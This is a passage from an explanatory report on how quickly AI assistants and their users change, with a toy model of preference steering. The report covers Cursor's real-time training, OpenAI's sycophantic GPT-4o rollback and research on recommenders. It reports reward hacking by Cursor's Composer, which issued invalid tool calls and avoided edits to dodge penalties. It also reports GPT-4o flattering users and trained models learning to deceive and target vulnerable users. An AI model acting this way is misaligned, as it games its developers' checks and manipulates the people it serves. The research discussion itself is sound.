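Trust is easier to build when drivers know each other. *Uber Surge Club*, a set of case notes, draws on a doctoral thesis to describe a 2016 log-off at Boston's airport. Drivers needed a license to work there, so the same people met regularly in the parking lot. They agreed to a 12-hour log-off and hired someone to make sure only two of them were online at a time. Fares rose at first, then stopped rising. The customer app showed several cars online, and the drivers suspected Uber had added fake ones to make them think others were breaking the strike. They gave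 up the log-off after Uber threatened to deactivate their accounts.

These drivers lead a fast platform, as Zrnic and colleagues point out, but they don't stick to one choice as a Stackelberg leader would. They log off until the fare goes up, then come back and accept customers before the algorithm can lower it again. Like the users in the fifth section who made high requests and then lower ones, they exploit a delay in the learner's response. An algorithm that lowered fares the moment drivers returned would take away most of their gain.

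### Shaping one's own feed

People don't need a coalition if the learner responds to them individually. Suppose that the assistant in the running game gives each user a personal supply θᵢ, with a weight w on that user's own requests and 1 − w on the average of a very large population. Each user's influence on their own supply is then w instead of 1/N, so everyone asks for

1/(0.75 − 0.25w).

With full personalization (w = 1), every user asks for 2 and gets the leader's outcome, no matter how many other users there are. With w = 0.5, every user asks for 1.6, the same as if they shared the assistant with only one other person.

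A music streaming service's recommendation system learns about songs from all listeners, but it chooses each person's next song largely from that person's own history. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of users who coordinate changes to their playlists to influence what a music service recommends to everyone. Changing one playlist had little effect, and the users needed many participants to succeed. A user who wanted to change only their own recommendations might not have needed anyone else.

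In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people try to do this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analyzed the results of 657. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about what the general population likes. Each person listened for a five-minute warm-up and then for another five minutes. Between the two sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in the recommendations couldn't explain differences in behavior.

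People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more. People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes also gave more of them, 11.7 on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time.

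The first comparison comes close to testing a personal feed against a shared model, since one group thought they were shaping their own recommendations and the other thought they were contributing to a general picture. But the second group didn't expect any recommendations, so it isn't a clean test.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These shares are rough because Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the answers, and its counts varied considerably between runs. One participant had given a "like" to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others avoided giving a "like" to songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many similar ones.

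These people anticipate the learner's response, but the experiment didn't measure whether their efforts would have improved their recommendations. They may also mislead the learner. Cen and colleagues point out that users may give more likes under a new algorithm because they are trying to correct its worse recommendations. A platform that treats likes as a sign of satisfaction would then keep the worse algorithm.

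In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied what one user can achieve on a real platform by running TikTok accounts that sent the app chosen signals. Some signals were explicit and others were implicit, such as how long the account watched a video. Both kinds changed what the accounts saw. The most effective explicit way to get rid of a topic was to mark videos as "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the app. When the accounts stopped signaling that they disliked a topic, it often came to dominate their feeds again. A single user can influence their own feed, but may have to keep sending the signals for the change to last.

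## How fast do AI assistants and their users change?

An assistant can adapt its replies to a user within seconds, while its developer may take from a few hours to several months to retrain the underlying model. People usually learn to use a new tool within minutes or days. What they want from it seems to change over weeks or longer, though few studies have measured this. Which side changes faster therefore depends on which part of the assistant and which change in people one compares.

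### Four ways an assistant changes

Within a conversation, the model stays the same, but its replies change because it has more text to respond to. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, is an extreme case because its Tab model makes a new prediction whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Tab predicts the programmer's next action and may suggest it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In an ordinary chat, users can also ask for a different kind of reply. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mentions custom instructions and promises a way to give real-time feedback.

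Stored memory carries what an assistant learns in one conversation into later ones. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves notes during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude takes this into account in the next conversation. Some business plans still offer an older version, which rewrites a summary every 24 hours. iClarified's *Anthropic Unifies Claude Memory Across Chat and Cowork* (2026) reported the switch in late August.

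ChatGPT's memory has changed in a similar direction. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that in 2024 the assistant mostly saved what users told it to remember. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. The latest version, which Thurrott (2026) dates to June 4, also revises memories as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. Memory responds to one person at a time, so each user has the individual influence that the previous section described for personal feeds.

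A new model changes the assistant for everyone. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Cursor has updated its coding model, Composer, at a similar pace. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (offthegridxp, 2026) counts three versions in the five months from October 2025, and Cursor announced a fourth on May 18, 2026. Jackson and colleagues write that most developers give users a new model only "every few months".

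### Training a model on live use

Cursor also updates its models between these releases, using feedback from people at work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the method in March 2026. It is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. Developers usually train coding models this way in simulated environments, but a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor avoids the problem by training on real users:

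1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how the rewards should change the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
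5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. Cursor keeps it this short because the method needs data from the same model that it is training. If the data instead show how users responded to an earlier version of the model, training is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

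Cursor ran an A/B test in which some users got the existing model and others got the new version of Composer 1.5. With the new version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many cycles these gains required, so the five-hour figure measures how often the model changes but not how much it changes each time. They say that the rewards are noisy and that progress requires large batches of data, which suggests that single steps are small.

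Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, with an even shorter cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is enough time to collect 25 to 33 million of them. To illustrate the reward, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain suppose that Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model could then get 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

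0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only if p is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

Fast updates can also make a model worse quickly. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model earns high rewards in a way its developers didn't intend, and Composer did this at least twice. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call brought no penalty, while a failed task earned a negative reward. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

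The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored going back to editing. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

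Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is too soon to capture slower changes in how people work, and this affects whether the model has an incentive to cause them. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait for feedback to lengthen as the model takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer that trains its models more slowly can still take only a day or two to change what hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within a week because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also reinforced users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

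OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including rewards for being correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

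OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old model back by Tuesday morning and that paying users would follow later that day.

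About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a very large population in two days. OpenAI had removed it five days after it first appeared, much faster than its usual ten weeks between major updates, because restoring an old model requires no training. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which means lengthening its evaluation window, in the terms of the fourth section.

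### How quickly people change what they do

People can adapt to a new system quickly if they see the results of their actions. In the cursor experiments (section 6), participants found a good position within 40-second trials. In the music player study (section 7), people changed how they used the like button within minutes of learning what the algorithm supposedly tracked. A tool with more features presumably takes longer to learn, perhaps days, but neither study can show how long people need to learn a full AI assistant.

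A single session is also long enough for an AI to affect people's judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of trials where it agreed. Over 300 trials, working with a biased AI made their own judgments more biased.

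Some of the best evidence on speed comes from vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" unusually often. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people had started to do the same in speech. The study's latest version covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation, up to April 2026. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than estimated (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

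Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it much less. Speakers and models had both changed within about two years, although other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than before.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller shift when they compared podcast episodes from before and after 2022, using 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms hardly changed. Individually, only five of the 20 increased significantly, and two decreased significantly. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift or the words were already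 spreading.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives stronger evidence of causation, but over a much shorter time. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break with unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

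Opinions can shift within one session too. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on two experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote a short essay about standardized testing, some of them with an AI that suggested phrases in favor of it. Afterwards, participants who had the AI were more favorable to testing than those who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

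The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, and again found a shift towards the AI's position. Warning people about the bias made no difference. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar effect on opinions about social media in an experiment with 1,506 people. None of these experiments shows how long the new opinions last, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

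### How quickly people change what they want

People may change how they use an assistant because they have learned how it works or because they want something different. In the running game, users who are learning move their demand μ towards their best response, 1 + 0.25θ. If their values change, the best response itself changes. For example, if the benefit they get from each unit of reassurance rises from 1 to 1.1 while supply θ stays at 1.2, they will settle at a demand of 1.4 instead of 1.3.

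Rising demand alone doesn't show a learner whether users have merely adapted or their values have changed. To find out, the learner would have to return supply to an earlier level and wait. Demand would also return to its earlier level if users had merely adapted, but it would stay higher if their values had changed.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring changing wants in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

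At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But after four weeks, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial interest. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later, so the higher interest seems to have come from repeated use.

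Participants also became more attached to the AI. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased over the month. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will come to want the AI more while liking it less. They found no benefit to people's emotional or social health after the four weeks.

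These results also help explain OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run.

Other studies also found that attachment can change within weeks, but their evidence on dependence is less clear. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. According to a summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the group's 89 members became significantly more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

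In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day were more dependent on it at the end, even after adjusting for their dependence at the first measurement. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing dependence may have caused the longer use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

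Changes over longer periods are even harder to measure. In May 2025, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, but gave no figures. The increase could have happened because users' values changed, because the models improved, or because users discovered that the assistant was good at giving such advice.

A model may change more slowly than its users even if its developer updates it often. In four weeks, a model with a five-hour update cycle can go through about 134 checkpoints, while one on GPT-4o's schedule will probably not have a major update at all. But the speed of change also depends on how much each update changes the behavior that people respond to. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by about one point a year on a ten-point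 scale. By that measure, assistants changed slowly enough for people to become attached to one long before the next was noticeably warmer.

### Typical speeds

In the table below, "measured" means that researchers observed the change over the stated time or that the developer reported the figure for its own system. "Inferred" means the figure is an estimate from release dates or indirect evidence.

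| What changes | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | | |
| Replies within a conversation | Seconds | Inferred from how the models work |
| Claude's stored memory | By the next conversation; 24 hours in the older version | Measured (developer's figure) |
| Cursor's Tab model | 1.5–2 hours per update | Measured (developer's figure) |
| Cursor's Composer model | About 5 hours per update | Measured (developer's figure) |
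| Withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update | 5 days from the start of its rollout | Measured (developer's dates) |
| Major updates to GPT-4o | About 10 weeks apart | Inferred from five updates in a year |
| New versions of Composer | 1–4 months apart | Inferred from release dates |
| **Users** | | |
| Learning to use a simple system | Seconds to minutes | Measured in laboratory tasks |
| Learning to use a full assistant | Minutes to days | Inferred from simpler tasks |
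| Adopting a chatbot's words | One session | Measured, but only minutes afterwards |
| Shifting an opinion while writing with AI | One session | Measured; how long it lasts is unknown |
| Spread of AI-associated words in speech | 1–2 years | Measured; the cause is less certain |
| Attachment and interest in AI companionship | About 4 weeks | Measured through people's own reports |
| Lasting change in values | Months to years | Inferred; no direct measurement |

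## Does faster updating make an assistant less likely to steer its users' preferences?

Faster updating makes an assistant less likely to steer its users' preferences only if the developer also judges each version over a short period and ignores long-run results when choosing between versions. Even then, users' preferences can change a lot without anyone steering them.

### The argument from short windows

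In the running game so far, the learner has lost 0.3 for each unit of demand. Many companies instead earn more when people use their product more. We can represent such a company by changing a from 0.3 to −0.3, so that the learner gains 0.3 for each unit of demand for reassurance. We assume that μ, the amount of reassurance users want, changes slowly. As in the fourth section, it closes a tenth of the gap to 1 + 0.25θ in each round.

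A provider that takes the whole reaction into account supplies 1.467. This is slightly more than users want, but the extra supply gradually makes them want more. A provider that measures its results sooner sees less of this benefit:

| Rounds before measuring | Share of reaction seen | Supply settles at | Demand settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.344 | 1.336 |
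| 10 | 65% | 1.411 | 1.353 |
| 22 | 90% | 1.450 | 1.362 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.467 | 1.367 |

With a window of one round, the provider raises supply by only 0.01 above the Nash level, compared with 0.13 if it sees everything.

Frequent updates and short windows often go together, as they do at Cursor, which usually gets feedback on its coding model within an hour. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) goes further and trains a model directly on raw conversations, using the message a user sends after each reply. This kind of training gives a model no credit for what the user will want next month.

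But the update interval and the evaluation window are separate choices. A developer could release a new version every five hours and still score versions by how many people subscribe three months later, or release one version a year and judge it by its first week. The patient learner in Tsoy and colleagues' model (section 4) updated rapidly and still steered almost as much as a slow one. The argument for fast updating therefore supports short evaluation windows instead.

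It also assumes that people's preferences change slowly, but some changes happen quickly enough to be detected in a fairly short window. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. For some participants, the model personalized its advice using earlier conversations or a survey. These participants differed from the others in both their attitudes and their behavior when seeking advice and sharing information.

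### What a short window can reward

A short window can also give a system a reason to influence people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied how a system's incentives depend on its *horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes this at first and gives the system a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives a reward of 100 for each new theory. Influencing Bob is worthwhile only if the system counts rewards over at least three steps, so a system with a shorter horizon has no incentive to do it. They also proved a more general result for a simple class of problems with two possible sets of preferences. If the system can earn a higher average reward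 after changing the user's preferences, then changing them is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough.

Clickbait, by contrast, earns a high reward immediately, but users then lose trust in the recommendations and give lower rewards afterwards. A system that counts only the immediate reward always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

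Real assistants show signs of the clickbait problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

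In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this sort got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The ratings don't show that users liked these conversations because of the risk, but a learner that trains on the ratings could still learn to produce more such conversations, however short its window. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, had a similar problem.

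### Preferences can move without an incentive

Even if a short window removed every incentive to steer, users' preferences would still shift. In the running game, users who get no reassurance from the assistant want 1. Once the assistant matches what they want, demand rises to 1.333 without any steering. A provider that steers for profit adds only another 0.033, so eliminating steering would prevent only about a tenth of the total shift. That proportion depends on the numbers chosen for the game, but some shift will occur whenever supply affects what people want.

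A learner that steers its users can even bring them closer to where they started. In the original game, where each unit of demand lowers the learner's payoff by 0.3, a learner that leads brings demand down to 1.3.

Farina and Perdomo write that a stable model "actively shapes data" to make its own predictions look optimal, so retraining won't reveal the shift. The data at 1.333 contain no sign that users once wanted less.

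*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found such a shift in a simulation. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Their preferences gradually adapted to what they expected the recommender to offer. Users whose preferences lay in two other regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there.

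A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement drove most users into one of these regions. A myopic recommender, which maximized only immediate engagement, pushed them the same way, but much less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which shifting users' preferences would increase engagement, so the simulation can't show how common this is.

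Beliefs can also shift when the AI has no incentive to shift them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people and an AI all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from people's views and reports a combined view back to them. People treat this as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views. They count those views twice, the AI learns from the result, and everyone's confidence grows.

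Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's view the same weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Nobody in this model looks ahead or gains from the false belief.

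They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their views. On each of four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The same small language model played all the people and the authority, so some of this agreement may come from the model itself.

Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations on a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. By their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a new version of a GPT model.

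We would expect this if each new version returned users' own views to them, but the evidence is mixed. Over the whole year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. New versions may, for example, have changed what people used the site for. If the feedback loop is the cause, updating more often would give it more chances to reduce diversity.

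### Choosing versions by long-run results

A provider can also steer its users by accident if it tests several versions and keeps the one with the best long-run results. Suppose version A of the assistant in the running game gives users exactly what they want, while version B always gives them 0.1 more. Demand starts at 1.333, and each unit of demand earns the provider 0.3.

| | Loss on the first day | Loss after users adjust |
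|---|---|---|
| Version A | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| Version B | −0.395 | −0.405 |

Version B does worse on the first day because it doesn't fit what users want, but it does better in the long run because its users come to want 1.367. A provider that chooses between versions by long-run results picks B and supplies 1.467, the same value it would have supplied if it had planned to steer. This happens even though neither version looks ahead, and the provider doesn't need to know why B does better. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this kind of long-run measure *long-term performative risk*.

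*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the effect in experiments. In one, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by ½ but raised its next reward by 1. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

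They then used *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperators tend to survive because an agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 per step, while one that keeps defecting earns −½. In large populations, agents often ended up cooperating, even though each agent's training reward hadn't changed.

Selecting more often made cooperation more likely, because each round of selection was another chance to favor cooperators. This happened even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest the reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

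The same could happen with an assistant. If one group of users has had version A for a year and another has had version B, B will win a one-day test because its users already want more. A short test can reward a slow change in preferences if the change happened before the test began.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommenders. They assumed that showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and that readers used the service less if they disliked what it showed them. When the researchers repeatedly selected the most accurate of 20 recommenders, accuracy improved faster. But readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, which made readers easier to predict. The extra change appeared only once recommenders were more than 60% accurate.

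One proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change the first one caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to move users between versions during a test.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on a signal chosen partly because it was linked to long-run use. The signal was the heart reaction, which users give to about one in a thousand messages. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

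The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as one of three rewards. They tested the resulting chatbots on at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

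Han and colleagues suggest using the predicted number of hearts, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. Their predictions closely matched the actual changes across ten earlier versions. They found retention much harder to predict but mention it as a possible future target. The study doesn't show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted, or that more hearts would make people stay.

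If a provider selected for engagement, it might favor some worrying behavior. In the chat logs analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but a company that selects versions by conversation length could favor such behavior without knowing what makes the conversations longer.

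### Steering with a rule instead of an update

Version B's response rule is to find out what the user wants and give 0.1 more. It can apply this rule within seconds, and the developer can replace the model every five hours without changing the result, as long as each new model keeps the rule. As in the fifth section, whether the assistant leads depends on how long the rule lasts, not on how quickly the assistant applies it.

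A learner with many users may be able to find such a rule without waiting for the slow reaction, because it can compare people who started using the assistant yesterday with people who started a year ago. The comparison may be misleading, since people who stay for a year probably liked the assistant more from the start, but it gives even a fast learner some information about slow changes.

A rule can also treat users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this produced better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Average results would hardly reveal this. A model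 that has learned such a rule can start manipulating a new user without any further update.

Users who understand a rule may respond in a way that protects them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates people who know that a chatbot may be telling them what they want to hear, but not how often. On average, they learned how sycophantic it was and gave its answers less weight. They quickly noticed when the chatbot was very sycophantic, which suggests that a provider that wanted to steer people would be safer with a milder bias.

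But anticipating a rule doesn't always protect users. Suppose users choose their requests deliberately and the provider commits to θ = 1.5μ − 1.333. Each extra unit they request raises supply by 1.5 units, so they ask for 2.667 and get it. Their cost is −0.889, the same as at the Nash equilibrium, but the provider earns twice as much from demand as it did there.

### Whose preferences should judge the result?

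When users lead in the running game, they do better by their own standards because the cost R that they are trying to reduce stays the same throughout. Preference drift is not an attempt to reduce a fixed cost. If preferences change slowly and an assistant follows them quickly, the population is in the leader's position, but nobody is using that position to pursue a goal.

Suppose supply affects people's wants twice as strongly as before, so they come to want 1 + 0.5θ. A fast assistant that matches their wants will end up supplying 2, and they will want 2. These are the same numbers as in the original population-led outcome, where users asked for 2 because they knew it would increase supply. Here nobody chose 2, but someone reading a log of requests couldn't tell the two cases apart. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly notes that repeated choices may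 reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on which preferences one uses to judge it. Suppose that people lose half the squared gap between what they get and what they want. The following table compares an assistant that matches their wants with one that always supplies 1:

| Policy | What people eventually want | Loss judged by what they wanted at first | Loss judged by what they eventually want |
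|---|---|---|---|
| Always supply 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Match their wants | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

People's original preferences favor the first policy, and their later preferences favor the second. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every set of preferences that a person could come to have. It compares eight standards for judging an AI system and finds a problem with each:

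| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those people have at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores any objections they had before the system influenced them |
| Those they had at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward some influence |
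| Current ones, if they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Current ones, counting only the next step | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All sets that people could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think that training on human ratings of finished answers comes closest to the second standard, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them. Retraining at intervals doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks what he wants, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new model will keep him as he is.

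This matters more as assistants become personalized. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalized assistants target the preferences they currently infer for a user, so they don't allow for changes in the user or in society.

### What each design choice prevents and costs

| Design choice | What it helps to prevent | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
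| Short update interval | Long exposure to a faulty version | Gives selection and feedback loops more chances to operate |
| Short evaluation window | Deliberate use of slow changes in preferences | Rewards flattery and clickbait, and misses slow harm |
| Long-run metrics | Tricks that users come to resent | Reward the provider for changing what people want |
| Fixed reference for preferences | Large shifts away from the reference | Lowers engagement and may block changes that people would welcome |

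A developer could get some of the benefit of a long window without the incentive it creates. It could track how users change over several months and use the results only to reject versions that seem to harm people, not to choose the version that keeps users longest. This is still a kind of selection, but it favors versions that avoid harm over those that raise demand.

A fixed reference penalizes the system for moving people away from some starting point. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how quickly a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy.

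Suppose the developer in the running game penalizes the learner whenever users' wants move away from 1. If the learner is myopic, the penalty doesn't change what it does, because it takes those wants as given. To respond to the penalty, it would have to predict how its supply affects users, which is the same knowledge it would need to steer them.

A penalty on the assistant's own behavior avoids this problem. If the developer adds ½(θ − 1)² to the learner's loss, even a myopic learner moves halfway back towards what users originally wanted. Supply then settles at 1.143 instead of 1.333, and demand at 1.286. The drawback is that users get less than they now want.

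Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty of this second kind in their 2022 simulation. They scored each recommendation by users' current preferences, by their original ones, and by the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalized recommenders maximized the sum of all three scores (higher is better):

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
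|---|---|---|---|
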